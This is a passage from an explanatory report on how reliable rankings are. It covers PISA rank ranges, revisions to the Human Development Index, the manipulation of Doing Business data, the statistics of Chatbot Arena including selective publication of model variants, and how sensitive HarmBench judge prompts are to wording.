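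Suppose 50 countries have almost identical true scores, measured with equal precision, and country A is a hundredth of a point ahead of the rest. Its true rank is first, but no test of this size could detect such a lead, and about half the time A's published score will be average or worse. Chance also spreads out the other 49 published scores, and the simulation treats that spread as real and adds more noise. When A's published score is average or worse, A comes first in well under 1% of the simulations, so the 95% range excludes its true rank. This means that a range that should miss A's true rank 5% of the time misses it at least half the time.

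Pairwise tests handle this case correctly. At least 95% of the time, they show no significant difference between A and any of the other 49 countries, so A's range runs from first to 50th. This very wide range reflects the real uncertainty about the order of countries that are almost identical.

Countries in PISA do not all have the same true average score, so the error in the OECD's ranges should be much smaller than in this example. It is most likely to matter in the middle of the table, where many countries have similar scores and the ranges may be too narrow.

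### Errors that no rank range includes

Every method described here relies on the published standard errors. The statistics website Understanding Uncertainty has argued that PISA's were too small. In the 2006 round, about half the pupils answered no reading questions, and only about a tenth answered all 28. The OECD used a statistical model to generate plausible reading scores for everyone. If the model was too simple, the generated scores varied too little and the national averages looked more precise than they were. The OECD has used a more flexible model since 2015, so the criticism may apply less to recent rounds.

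A question can also be harder in one language than in another, which would shift a country's score no matter how many pupils took the test. Several countries, including the United States, Canada and the Netherlands, missed at least one of PISA's sampling standards in 2025. If the schools or pupils who declined to take part would have done worse than the rest, the average is too high, and the standard error does not reflect this bias. A rank range also holds only for the scoring method that produced the data. This matters for AI models on HarmBench, where researchers have scored the same answers under twelve sets of judge instructions.

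### Are wide ranges any use?

Although Belgium could be anywhere from 15th to 29th in science, the OECD's science table distinguishes most pairs of countries. Only 288 of the 4,095 pairs, or 7%, show no significant difference. The table is poor at ordering neighbours, since 81 of the 90 pairs of adjacent countries show no significant difference. Correcting for the number of tests would raise both figures, but PISA would still separate countries far better than the A-level tables separated schools.

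Wide ranges hide some information. Belgium is more likely to be close to 21st than to 15th, but a range doesn't show this. Not everyone needs 95% confidence, either. Parents who have to choose between two schools that are otherwise alike should pick the one with the higher adjusted score, even if the difference is not significant, because the higher score is more likely to belong to the better school. A range can't replace the scores for them. But a minister who announces that the country has overtaken its neighbour is making a factual claim, and needs evidence that the difference is real.

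Giving each country its own range of ranks represents the results more accurately than grouping countries into bands, although bands would make the table easier to read. In science, Belgium's score did not differ significantly from Poland's or Portugal's, but Poland's was significantly higher than Portugal's. Putting all three in one band would hide that difference, and any boundary between Poland and Portugal would separate Belgium from one of them. With individual ranges, Belgium's can overlap both of the others. Narrowing the ranges would require more data, with roughly four times as many schools and pupils needed to halve the standard errors.

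## The Human Development Index and Doing Business: revising and correcting country rankings

PISA's rank ranges describe the uncertainty in a single edition. Annual country indexes have a further problem, because their publishers keep changing figures that readers have already used. These changes are of three main kinds. A data update replaces a figure with a better measurement of the same thing, such as a census count in place of an estimate. A method change alters the measures, weights or formula, so the same facts produce a different score. A correction replaces a score that did not follow from the index's own data and rules.

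The United Nations has often updated the data in its Human Development Index and has changed the formula several times. The World Bank also changed the method for its Doing Business ranking often, and in 2020 it had to correct figures that its staff had altered under pressure.

### The Human Development Index and its formulas

The UN Development Programme (UNDP) has published the Human Development Index since 1990, as a broader measure of development than national income. The index combines health, education and income, each on a scale from 0 to 1. Health is life expectancy at birth. In the years before 2010, education combined adult literacy with school enrolment, income was GDP per person adjusted for local prices, and the index was the plain average of the three:

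$$HDI_{old} = \frac{H + E + I}{3}$$

In 2010 UNDP replaced literacy and enrolment with the years of schooling that adults have had and the years that a child starting school can expect. It replaced GDP with gross national income, and it took the geometric mean instead of the average:

$$HDI_{new} = \sqrt[3]{H \times E \times I}$$

As in the university simulations, multiplying scores penalises unevenness and can reverse the order of two countries. For example, one country might score 0.9 on both health and education but 0.3 on income, while another scores 0.68 on all three. The first leads by 0.70 to 0.68 under the old formula but trails by 0.62 to 0.68 under the new one.

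UNDP had already changed the formula several times by then. *Classification, Detection and Consequences of Data Error* (Wolff, Chong and Auffhammer, 2011) measured how much those earlier revisions mattered for 99 countries between 1990 and 2006. At the time, UNDP sorted countries into low, medium and high human development, with boundaries at 0.5 and 0.8. These labels affected decisions such as drug pricing. Merck offered discounts of up to 90% to countries in the low group and 75% to those in the medium group.

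Wolff and colleagues isolated the effect of data updates by calculating the index for each past year twice with that year's formula, once from the figures UNDP had originally printed and once from the figures it held in 2006. The standard deviation of a country's revisions averaged 0.026 and ranged from 0.004 for the United States to 0.069 for Syria. Less developed countries tended to have larger revisions.

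They then treated each country's 2006 score as the centre of a bell curve of that width and calculated how much of the curve fell on the wrong side of a boundary. Brazil, at 0.79, had a 37% chance of belonging in the high group instead of the medium one. These probabilities added up to about ten misclassified countries, or 11%.

For formula changes, the paper applied the three formulas UNDP had used to the same 2006 data and compared the results. The standard deviation averaged 0.072, almost three times as large, and the expected share of misclassified countries rose to 21%.

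The largest share came from the boundaries, which UNDP had kept at 0.5 and 0.8 through every change of formula. In 1990 Morocco and Egypt were the countries closest to 0.5. The latest formula would have given them 0.54 and 0.56 for that year, so the equivalent boundary would have been 0.55. By the same reasoning, the upper boundary should have dropped to 0.70. Moving both would have put 34% of the 99 countries, and 45% of the developing ones, in a different group.

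These three shares overlap, so they cannot be added. The second also counts every formula change as error, although UNDP made the changes to improve the index, as Wolff and colleagues acknowledge. It is still a fair measure of how much a country's label depended on the year someone looked it up.

The estimate for ranks is less convincing. In 10,000 simulated rankings that combined data and formula errors, countries landed an average of nine places from their published rank, and the average 95% interval extended 21 places to one side of that rank and 20 to the other. But the simulation drew each country's error independently, while a new formula moves many countries together. The formula changes had lowered scores near 0.8 and raised scores near 0.5. Compressing the scale this way can change scores a lot while leaving the order mostly intact, so the true displacement was probably smaller than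 the simulated one.

Wolff and colleagues wanted the UN to drop the groups. By 2006 developing countries' scores had bunched around both boundaries, where the labels are least reliable. The researchers did not investigate the cause but warned that a government might have a reason to adjust its statistics if a score of 0.49 brought more aid than 0.51. UNDP kept the groups and since 2014 has used four, with boundaries at 0.55, 0.70 and 0.80.

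### Why the UN recalculates past years

In 2000 UNDP put Portugal's Human Development Index for 1975 at 0.73, below Venezuela's, but by 2006 it had revised that figure to 0.79, well above Venezuela's. Comparing the 1975 score from the older report with the latest score from the newer one would therefore overstate Portugal's progress by 0.06.

The UN's Human Development Reports therefore warn readers not to compare scores or ranks across editions. For comparisons over time, each report includes a series that UNDP recalculates for selected years back to 1990, using the latest data and the current formula. A country's rise in this series cannot be due to a new formula. Times Higher published no comparable series for universities when it overhauled its ranking in 2010.

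A recalculated series cannot replace the original editions, because it changes every time UNDP updates the data. A researcher who wants to know why Merck gave a country a certain discount in 2003 needs the score Merck saw. Wolff and colleagues had to copy the old scores by hand from past reports. Two of them did this separately, and they checked that the copies were identical before beginning the analysis.

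### How Doing Business scored a country

Doing Business ranked countries by how easy their regulations made it for small and medium-sized firms to do business. The World Bank published 17 editions, the last in October 2019. Its evaluators later counted 681 projects, worth $15.5 billion in lending, that had used the index in some way. Alfaro, Auerbach and colleagues (2021) report the evaluators' figures in *Doing Business*, a review that the Bank commissioned from six outside economists.

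The Bank asked lawyers, accountants and other local experts about an imaginary company that obeyed every rule. The experts estimated, for instance, how many days it would need to register and how many hours it would spend on its taxes. Because the company was imaginary, the Bank could ask about the same one in every country, though its features varied by topic.

The 2020 edition had 41 measures in ten topics. The Bank put most measures on a scale from 0 to 100 by comparing a country's result $y$ with the best and worst results on record:

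$$\text{score} = 100 \times \frac{\text{worst} - y}{\text{worst} - \text{best}}$$

If the worst result for registering a company is 100 days and the best is zero, a country that takes 25 days scores 75. The World Bank averaged the measures within each topic, then averaged the ten topics to get the total. Paying taxes had four measures, so each counted for 2.5% of a country's total. Many countries had similar totals, so small changes in regulation could move a country many places in the ranking.

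### Chile's fall in the ranking

Chile's published Doing Business rank ranged from 25th to 57th, according to the Centre for Financial Accountability, an advocacy group. It fell under the socialist president Michelle Bachelet, rose under her conservative successor, Sebastián Piñera, and fell again after Bachelet returned to office in 2014. In January 2018 Paul Romer, the World Bank's chief economist, told the *Wall Street Journal* that changes in method had caused these moves, and he apologised to Chile.

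Sandefur and Wadhwa of the Center for Global Development, a Washington think tank, tested the claim in *Why the World Bank Should Ditch the "Doing Business" Rankings* (2018). They recalculated the rankings from 2006 to 2018 using the same method and countries throughout. They concluded that Chile's large moves came from changes in the method, and that its laws and policies had barely changed.

Romer did a similar calculation for a shorter period in *Doing Business* (2018), a post on his website. He used only the variables available for all five editions from 2014 to 2018 and found that Chile fell five places. In the published ranking, it had fallen 23 places by the 2017 edition and was still 21 places down a year later. The Centre for Financial Accountability reports that one new measure in the tax topic caused much of the fall, taking Chile from 33rd to 120th in that topic.

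Even with a constant method, a country's rank depends on which measures someone chooses to keep. The Bank added no measures between the 2017 and 2018 editions, so its ranking, like Romer's, had a constant method for that year. Yet Chile rose two places in the Bank's ranking and fell in Romer's. Romer advised readers to look for longer trends and not to make much of yearly changes.

Romer soon said that he had not meant to suggest political manipulation and had seen no sign of it. Sandefur and Wadhwa also thought manipulation unlikely, and they found much smaller gaps for most other countries. They were more concerned that the Bank could see how a new method would affect countries before adopting it. They argued that if an innocent change had put Chile first instead of 57th, the team would surely have looked at the method again. A publisher that double-checks only surprising results can bias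 a ranking without intending to.

In the Center for Global Development's *Wrong Criticisms of Doing Business* (2018), Shanta Devarajan, the Bank's senior director for development economics, defended the changes. An outside review in 2013 had recommended a broader set of measures, and the Bank had consulted governments and academics before introducing them. The Bank discouraged readers from comparing ranks across the change. He wrote that a fully consistent series was impossible because the Bank no longer collected some of the old data.

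These are good reasons for changing an index. But the Bank also promoted year-to-year moves, which made its warning easy to miss. According to the Center for Global Development, the Bank announced in October 2017 that India had jumped from 130th to 100th. On the revised data that the Bank later put online, India had started at 123rd, according to an article republished by Scroll.in, so about a quarter of the jump came from the revision. India had also carried out eight reforms that year, which Sandefur accepted were genuine.

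### The altered figures

In June 2020 eight members of the Doing Business team reported irregularities in the 2018 and 2020 editions. According to the World Bank's *Data Integrity in the Production Process of the Doing Business Report* (2020), all eight told the Bank's internal auditors that they had manipulated data themselves. Nine of the 15 team members the auditors interviewed said they had been pressured, directly or indirectly, to manipulate data.

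The Bank suspended the ranking in August and issued corrections in December. The table gives the corrected positions, as reported by the Taipei Times (2020), GKToday's *World Bank’s updated Doing Business rankings* and AzVision's *Azerbaijan among world’s top ten reformers* (2020).

| Country | Edition | Published rank | Corrected rank | Further effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 2018 | 78 | 85 | Fell seven places from 2017 instead of staying level |
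| Saudi Arabia | 2020 | 62 | 63 | Lost first place on the list of top improvers |
| United Arab Emirates | 2020 | 16 | 16 | Slightly lower score |
| Azerbaijan | 2020 | 34 | 28 | Joined the ten top improvers |

A 0.8-point correction to China's score, from 65.3 to 64.5, lowered its rank by seven places. The Bank calculated the new rank with every other country's published data unchanged. The correction also moved the seven countries just below China up one place each, although nobody had altered their data. Other indexes needed corrections too. The Bush Institute's *World Bank Doing Business Report* (2022) notes that Doing Business was a key part of the institute's own scorecard of countries' competitiveness.

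The Bank hired the law firm WilmerHale to find out who had ordered the changes. In *Investigation of Data Irregularities in Doing Business 2018 and Doing Business 2020*, Machen, Jones and colleagues (2021) describe months of complaints from Chinese officials about their country's rank. At the time, the Bank was trying to raise capital from its member governments and expected China to play a key role.

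On 16 October 2017 a manager approved the final 2018 report, with China in 85th place. The next day, aides to the Bank's president, Jim Yong Kim, asked the team to simulate adding Hong Kong's data to China's. That would have lifted China to 70th, but Kristalina Georgieva, then the Bank's chief executive, ruled it out for political reasons. The team also considered using the better of Beijing's and Shanghai's results instead of their weighted average, but the same rule would have raised other countries too.

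A few team leaders then looked for individual figures they could plausibly question. They changed three, including a judgement about a Chinese law on secured loans, and China returned to 78th. Experts disagreed about the law's effect, which made that change easier to justify. No other country had the same law, so no other score had to change.

The investigators concluded that pressure from Georgieva and from Kim's aides had led to the changes, but found no evidence that Kim had directly ordered them. Georgieva told Devex, in *The World Bank’s Doing Business scandal*, that she fundamentally disagreed with the findings about her role. By then she headed the International Monetary Fund, whose board reviewed the case in October 2021 and kept her in office.

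For the 2020 edition, the investigators traced the changes to Simeon Djankov, a founder of the index and by then a director at the Bank. Jordan led the draft list of top improvers, and a check had confirmed its data. On Djankov's instructions, the team looked for ways to raise Saudi Arabia's score above Jordan's. The United Arab Emirates had a similar tax system, so its score had to change too. Djankov also told the team not to count three reforms in Azerbaijan. He said that he doubted the reforms were real and that leaving them out was right.

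Djankov also brought forward a new way of scoring the protection of minority shareholders after learning that it would lower Azerbaijan's score. The Bank normally consulted governments before making such a change. Its managers later called the new scoring technically sound, and the team had applied it to every country. A changelog could truthfully have described the change as an improvement in method without revealing why it was made that year.

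The data manipulation moved ranks less than some ordinary method changes had. China gained seven places from altered data, while Chile's published fall was at least 16 places larger than its fall under Romer's constant method. A reader tracking a country's progress could be misled more by overlooking a method change than by trusting the manipulated figures.

### Closure and a successor without ranks

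The Bank ended Doing Business on 16 September 2021, the day it released WilmerHale's findings. Two weeks earlier, Alfaro and colleagues, whose panel included Sandefur, had recommended keeping the project but removing the total score and the ranking. A panel had given the same advice in 2013, but the Bank had refused, arguing that competition for a higher rank encouraged governments to reform and that someone else would compile a ranking if it stopped. Alfaro and colleagues replied that the Bank and its clients would give an outsider's ranking less weight, which they saw as an advantage.

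Defenders had a good case for the data. Even after the irregularities came to light, the World Bank (2020) called the report a valuable tool that helped countries compare regulations and build momentum for reform. Alfaro and colleagues agreed that no other source offered comparable data on this scale. The Bank could also cite academic studies for nine topics that linked better scores to outcomes such as lower corruption or more lending to businesses.

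Nearly all of those studies compared countries at one point in time, so they could not show that a country would benefit from improving its score. Only one examined what happened when scores changed. The experts' estimates of how long it took to start a business also had almost no correlation, across countries, with the times that firms reported in the Bank's own surveys. The two figures measure different things, since the experts assumed full compliance with the law. Even so, a government could rise in the ranking without changing much for firms.

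The replacement, Business Ready (B-READY), appeared in October 2024 after two delays, according to Azizi Search's *Doing Business Report*. It draws on surveys of firms as well as experts. The Bank scores each economy by topic and on three broader "pillars": the quality of regulation, the public services that support it, and how efficiently firms can comply in practice. It publishes no total score or overall ranking, so governments no longer have a single rank to defend, though they can still compare themselves with their neighbours on each topic.

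### Records, data and independence

A public record of method changes could have settled much of the argument over Chile. The Bank could have listed the new measures and printed each country's rank with and without them. To do this, a publisher has to collect the old and new measures together for at least one year. It also has to keep past editions available, just as AI leaderboard operators need to keep the scores from earlier versions. Sandefur and Wadhwa had to assemble the older Doing Business rankings from PDF reports because the Bank had removed them from the historical data on its website.

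But exposing the changes to China's data would have required an internal record rather than a public changelog, because staff made them before publication. The auditors counted 112 data changes that the team had made to the 2018, 2019 and 2020 editions after circulating drafts within the Bank. None had documented approval from senior managers in the research department. Only nine lacked an adequate written reason, and those nine were the irregularities that staff had reported. Anyone who had checked the reasons before publication would have had just those nine to investigate. The data system made such checks harder, because 11 users could unlock a country's figures and the system kept no record when they did.

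Outsiders could recalculate Chile's rank because the Bank published its results for each indicator. They could not check the judgement about China's loan law in the same way, because the experts' individual answers were confidential. Alfaro and colleagues proposed publishing those answers without names, so that researchers could reproduce every score and governments would find it harder to pressure the experts.

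Even with open data, the Bank would have been ranking its own shareholders and customers. Saudi Arabia paid it for advice, partly on matters that Doing Business measured, and a better rank made the advice look effective. After the 2018 edition, the Bank also worked with China on projects to improve the country's results. Machen and colleagues recommended routine outside audits and stronger protection for the team against pressure from senior managers, advisory staff and governments. They also suggested keeping ranks within the team until the report was final. In 2017, Kim's office had received China's rank almost three weeks before publication, which left time to change it.

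## Chatbot Arena: a few votes, private testing and unannounced removals

Chatbot Arena ranks AI models by users' preferences and does not measure safety. A user who asks for something harmful may vote for the model that provides it. The leaderboard is useful here because its operators have released many of the votes, and researchers have studied them and the leaderboard's history more closely than they have studied any safety leaderboard.

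A group from several universities, including UC Berkeley, launched Chatbot Arena in May 2023 under the name LMSYS. The project later became a company, LMArena, which now calls itself Arena. Visitors type a prompt, read answers from two unnamed models, and vote for one or declare a tie. Visitors had cast about 3 million votes by April 2025.

### From votes to scores

A plain win rate would favour a model that happened to meet weak opponents. Chatbot Arena therefore uses the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method from 1952 that sports analysts also use. Each AI model gets a score $R$, and the chance that model A beats model B depends only on the gap between their scores:

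$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

Software finds the scores that make the recorded votes most likely, counting a tie as half a win for each side. Only the gaps between scores matter, so the operators fix one model's score at an arbitrary number and set the others relative to it.

Suppose model A wins 60 of its 100 battles against B, and B wins 60 of its 100 against C. A 60% win rate corresponds to a gap of about 70 points, so A is about 140 points ahead of C. The formula then predicts that A would beat C 69% of the time, even if the two have never been compared directly. This lets the operators rank hundreds of models without testing every pair, but it makes A's lead over C depend partly on battles between B and C.

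### Two votes out of 57,477

Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, asked how few votes they could remove and still change the model in first place. Trying every combination was impossible, since there are more than $10^{194}$ ways to pick 57 votes out of 57,000. They used a shortcut:

1. Calculate the scores from all the votes, and start with the closest pair of models that would have to swap places.
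2. For each vote, estimate how much the gap between the two would shrink without it.
3. Remove the votes with the largest estimated effects.
4. Recalculate all the scores from the remaining votes and check whether the order has changed.

The estimates in step 2 are approximate, so the method can miss a set of votes that would change the order. But step 4 is exact, so every change it reports is real.

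Removing two of the 57,477 votes in a Chatbot Arena dataset swapped the first- and second-place models, both preview versions of GPT-4. In each of those votes, one of the previews had lost to a far weaker model, ranked 43rd in one case and 45th in the other. Removing three votes changed which models were in the top five.

Huang and colleagues ran the same check on other platforms and, for comparison, on two sports. MT-bench is a set of 80 prepared questions, while the other AI platforms in the table take prompts from the public.

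| Dataset | Who decided the winner | Removed to change first place | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | Users | 2 | 57,477 | 0.003% |
| NBA basketball | Game result | 17 | 109,892 | 0.015% |
| Chatbot Arena | AI judge | 9 | 49,938 | 0.018% |
| Vision Arena | Users | 28 | 29,845 | 0.09% |
| Webdev Arena | Users | 18 | 10,501 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena | Users | 61 | 24,469 | 0.25% |
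| MT-bench | AI judge | 40 | 2,400 | 1.7% |
| ATP tennis | Match result | 6 | 278 | 2.2% |
| MT-bench | Experts | 92 | 3,355 | 2.7% |

The researchers suggest that MT-bench's ranking was more stable because of its expert voters and carefully written questions. That may be part of the reason, but MT-bench also had only six models, and the number of votes needed to change the top rank depends heavily on how far apart the top two are. Changing the top rank in the basketball data took a smaller share of results than in every AI dataset except one, even though basketball results involve no voter error.

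Two votes can reverse only a near-tie. Removing two surprising losses from a model with 3,000 votes raises its score by roughly half a point, while the standard error of that score is about six points. The standard errors already showed that the two GPT-4 previews were too close to rank. The researchers also deliberately chose the votes that most affected the order, and removing two at random would almost never have changed it.

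The check is still useful where the operators have used intervals to declare a single leader. Huang and colleagues found platforms where one model held first place alone on that basis, but no longer did after they removed a small share of the votes.

It also shows which votes to inspect. In *Study*, a February 2026 MIT News article, senior author Tamara Broderick says that some of the influential votes look like mistakes by users who misclicked or weren't paying attention. Deleting votes because they look wrong would be risky, because a model that is 300 points ahead should still lose about 15% of its battles, and removing its surprising defeats would inflate its score. The researchers suggest asking voters how confident they are, so that the operators could give doubtful votes less weight without having to guess later which ones were mistakes.

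### Publishing the best of several variants

Before a release, a developer can enter several unnamed variants of a model in Chatbot Arena and learn how each one scores. The operators list only models that the public can use, so the other variants' scores stay private. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) investigated this practice in *The Leaderboard Illusion*. They disclosed that several of them worked at Cohere, a developer whose models compete on the leaderboard.

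From January to March 2025, the researchers ran a script that entered about 150 battles a day and asked the unnamed models who had made them. They counted 27 variants from Meta before its Llama 4 release and ten from Google, but none from academic laboratories. The models' answers can be wrong, so these counts are approximate. The researchers also could not see the private scores, so they could show that Meta had the opportunity to pick the best of 27 variants but not whether it did.

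Meta submitted a version of Llama 4 Maverick that differed from the downloadable one. Chatbot Arena's operators said in a statement, reproduced by the programmer Simon Willison (2025), that Meta had customised the listed version to appeal to human voters and should have made this clearer. They added the downloadable version to the Arena and promised to update their rules.

Picking the best of several scores inflates the result even if all the variants are identical. According to Singh and colleagues, the standard error of a score based on $n$ votes against evenly matched opponents is about

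$$\sigma = \frac{347}{\sqrt{n}}$$

With 3,000 votes, the standard error of a variant's score is 6.3 points. A single variant is as likely to score too high as too low, but the highest score among several is probably too high by chance. If the errors follow a bell curve, the best of two identical variants will score about 4 points too high on average, the best of ten about 10 points and the best of 27 about 13 points.

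The researchers tried this on the real leaderboard by entering the same Cohere model twice. One copy scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, with four other models between them. Arena replied that the confidence intervals overlapped, so the difference was ordinary noise. That is true, but a developer can still gain places from such noise by publishing only the higher score.

Most developers would test variants that differ in quality, and much of the gain is then real. Suppose the true scores of 27 variants have a standard deviation of 20 points. The highest measured score will be about 42 points above the average variant's. About 38 of those points reflect a better model, and 4 are luck. Singh and colleagues overstate the case by calling the whole gain bias. Arena argues that a good benchmark should help developers find their best model, and these figures support that.

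The comparison between developers can still be unfair. In one simulation by Singh and colleagues, a developer with the weaker family of models ranked higher because it could choose among several variants, while its rival submitted only one. The ranking also measures how well a model wins votes on Chatbot Arena, which may have little to do with how useful it is elsewhere.

The size of the effect depends on how different the variants are. In the paper's simulation, the gain was about 50 points for 20 variants, but Arena objected that the simulated spread between variants was arbitrary. Arena estimated a gain of 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. The formula above gives about 14 points for 50 identical variants, so the two sides disagree mainly about how much real variants differ.

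### Unequal access to votes and prompts

Developers who serve their own models also learn from the battles, because they can see every prompt that users send to those models. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI received 20.4% of the data and Google 19.2%, while 83 models with downloadable weights together received 29.7%. On its busiest day, one Google or OpenAI model appeared in about 34% of the sampled battles, compared with 3.3% for a model from the start-up Reka. Arena replied that it shows the best models more often to improve users' experience.

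Past prompts can help a developer prepare for future ones. About 7% of the prompts that Cohere received in December 2024 came up again word for word in January. To test how much Chatbot Arena data helps, Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a small model on mixtures containing different shares of it. On 500 prompts taken from the site, the copy trained without Arena data won 23.5% of its comparisons with Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, and the copy trained on 70% Arena data won 49.9%. Adding Arena data did not improve scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge.

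Arena pointed out that an AI judge had decided those comparisons, so the gain might not carry over to human votes. The experiment is still good evidence that a developer can train for this kind of prompt without making the model better in general.

### How removals affect the models that remain

The operators sometimes stop entering older models in battles. By April 2025 they had listed 47 models as retired, but Singh and colleagues found that 205 of the 243 public models were hardly appearing in battles any more, including 80% of proprietary models and almost 90% of open ones.

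Stopping a model's battles makes its score less reliable because the kinds of question users ask change over time. The share of prompts in languages other than English rose from 24% in April 2023 to 44% in January 2025. A model whose battles stopped early has a score based on the older mix of prompts, but the Bradley-Terry model treats those results as if they still applied.

Singh and colleagues simulated the effect of removing a model, using four models and two types of task. Model B beat model D 90% of the time on the first task but only 20% of the time on the second. With equal numbers of both tasks, B would win 55% of its battles with D, which corresponds to a lead of about 35 points. If D is removed before the second task appears, B's win rate against it stays at 90%, which corresponds to a lead of about 380 points. Because the scores are linked, the other models' scores change too.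 In the simulation, removing D halfway through put B and C too high and A too low.

Removals can also break the chains of comparisons that link models. If two groups of models have never faced each other or a common opponent, the votes can't be used to measure how far apart the groups are. In a second simulation, with seven models and too few links between them, four were ranked in the wrong positions.

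The researchers chose the win rates and the missing battles themselves, so they showed that removals can distort a ranking but didn't measure how far removals had moved any real model on Chatbot Arena. The operators still count old battles against models they no longer list. This preserves the links but also keeps results from an older mix of prompts.

### What the operators changed

Arena denied having an "unstated policy" on private tests, noting that it had published its rules in March 2024. Those rules (LMSYS, 2024) already restricted the leaderboard to models that outsiders could use. Arena also said it had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models in 2025, more than for OpenAI or xAI. But it promised to state explicitly that every developer could test several variants, which suggests the earlier rules had not made this clear. LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy* later included that statement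 and announced a public list of retired models from June 2025.

Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records further changes. In July 2025 the operators began giving less weight to common kinds of battles, to compensate for showing some models more than others. This widened the confidence intervals and produced more ties. In September they started removing votes from users with statistically unusual voting patterns, which is safer than deleting individual surprising votes. They also began marking the scores of privately tested models as "preliminary" until enough new votes came in after release.

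New votes only gradually reduce the inflation that luck adds to a selected score. If the operators pool 3,000 votes from before the release with 3,000 from after it, half of the inflation remains. Counting only the later votes would remove all of it. In July 2026, Arena restricted Claude Fable 5's scores on four of its leaderboards to votes from 1 July onwards, but gave no reason in the changelog.

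Singh and colleagues had asked the operators to go further by publishing every variant's score and limiting how many variants each developer could test at once, for example to three. Arena's policy as of April 2026, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, still lets developers test several variants, receive the results privately and withdraw a variant during testing. Readers who don't know how many variants a developer tried cannot estimate how much luck contributed to the published score.

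The operators have also changed how they show uncertainty. Each model now has a unique rank, shown beside a "rank spread" from the best to the worst rank it could have. Arena calculates the best rank as one plus the number of models whose entire confidence interval lies above the model's own.

This is close to the rank ranges for PISA, but it doesn't adjust for the number of models. If two models' scores both have a standard error of $s$, spreads based on 95% intervals separate the models once their scores are $3.9s$ apart. A single test of the difference needs only $2.8s$, but a Bonferroni correction for 100 comparisons would need about $4.9s$. The spreads can therefore be too narrow in a long table.

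Some revisions have changed scores without any change in the models. In May 2026 Arena began adding votes it had collected elsewhere on the site since March, and warned that scores might shift slightly. In September it changed a measure of how well AI agents respond to corrections. The old version rewarded models for fixing mistakes but gave no credit for avoiding them, so a model that made more mistakes had more chances to score. Arena explained the change and promised to publish past scores under the new method, much as the UN does for its development index.

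### Which problems affect safety tests

A few results can also decide the order of models in a prompt-based safety test, as they could for the closest models in Zhang's HarmBench results. Each prompt counts equally, so anyone with the individual verdicts can list the prompts responsible without a special method.

Picking the best variant may be a bigger problem for safety tests than for Chatbot Arena. Suppose a developer has ten variants that would each give harmful answers to 5% of prompts in the long run, but tend to fail on different prompts. On a test of 400 prompts, the best of them will score about 3.4% on average. That would put it third in Zhang's table, though its true rate would put it fifth. Chatbot Arena's new votes gradually correct this kind of luck, but running the same prompts again would mostly preserve it. A fairer score requires prompts that weren't used to choose the variant.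 New prompts also help if a developer has trained a model on the old ones.

Removing a model from a safety leaderboard does not change the other models' harmful-response rates. But if a developer withdraws an old model and the operators later change the evaluation protocol, they cannot run the new test on that model, so it drops out of any recalculated series.

Some tests related to safety do use linked scores. *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models* (Angelopoulos, Chiang and Patil, 2024) describes a version of the method that RedTeam Arena uses to rank models together with the people who try to make them misbehave. A model's score there depends partly on the skill of its attackers, which the operators have to estimate from the same contests.

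## HarmBench: the same answers under twelve sets of judge instructions

Chatbot Arena's scores come from people's votes, but researchers who run safety tests such as HarmBench usually have an AI judge label the answers. The judge's instructions can reasonably be worded in many ways. In April 2026 Zhang measured how much the wording matters by having one judge label the same answers under twelve versions of its instructions.

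### The experiment

HarmBench's 400 text requests fall into seven categories: copyright (100 requests), cybercrime (67), illegal activities (65), misinformation (65), chemical and biological weapons and drugs (56), harassment (25) and general harm (22). Zhang sent them to six models and collected one answer to each at a temperature of 0, the setting at which a model should always pick the most likely word. Claude Sonnet 4-6, one of the six models, then judged every answer twelve times.

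All twelve versions defined harm as specific information that someone could act on. Half told the judge to split an answer into separate claims and check each one, and the other half told it to assess the answer as a whole. Half of each group also gave the judge a persona, such as an experienced safety evaluator, while the rest only stated the task. Zhang wrote three phrasings of each of the four combinations.

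The answers stayed the same, so differences between versions of the instructions come from the judging. Zhang discarded 4.6% of the roughly 28,800 verdicts because the judge had not returned them in a readable format. A check in the paper suggests that discarding them made little difference, but it shows a swing of 6.4 points for GLM-5 instead of the 18.6 in the main results, so it seems to be based on different data.

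### Large swings in the rates

| Model | Lowest harmful-response rate | Highest | Swing (points) | Largest swing from rephrasing alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 13.3% | 37.5% | 24.2 | 20.1 |
| GLM-5 | 7.9% | 26.6% | 18.6 | 14.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4-6 | 4.8% | 21.9% | 17.1 | 13.9 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 3.9% | 17.7% | 13.8 | 10.7 |
| MiniMax M2 | 0.0% | 4.2% | 4.2 | 3.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 3.2% | 5.2% | 2.1 | 2.1 |

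The last column compares only phrasings of the same combination, and these differences in wording account for most of the total swing. The planned differences between instructions had smaller effects. Judging answers as a whole gave an average rate of 13.6%, compared with 10.7% for checking claims, and dropping the persona raised the average from 11.4% to 12.9%.

The share of DeepSeek's answers judged harmful rose from 13.3% to 33.3% between two phrasings of the instructions that both gave the judge a persona and told it to check claims. One phrasing called the judge "an expert in AI safety assessment", and the other called it "a seasoned content safety specialist". The verdict on roughly 80 of DeepSeek's 400 answers changed from not harmful to harmful.

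This is a serious problem for anyone who sets a safety threshold. A buyer who accepts only models with a rate below 10% could choose from five of the six models under the most lenient wording but only two under the strictest.

Some of the variation probably comes from randomness in the judge, because Zhang collected only one verdict per answer for each wording. Tamba (2026), in *Necessary but Not Sufficient*, tested a safety-evaluation tool from Japan's AI Safety Institute and found that a temperature of 0 reduced flips between identical runs, but one or two of seven borderline items still got inconsistent verdicts. GPT-4.1's swing amounts to about eight answers, so this randomness could explain much of it. It can't explain DeepSeek's swing, because the third phrasing gave DeepSeek its highest rate in all four combinations, and random flips would not keep producing the highest rate under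 the same phrasing.

It is less clear that the twelve versions meant the same thing. Zhang intended them to, but had nobody else check. Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) did have their rewrites checked for *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, a study of judges that read records of AI agents' actions. Three annotators had to agree that a rewritten safety policy kept the original's meaning in six respects, including its scope, exceptions and implied threshold. The researchers also ran the original policy three times to measure how often verdicts changed when the wording stayed the same.

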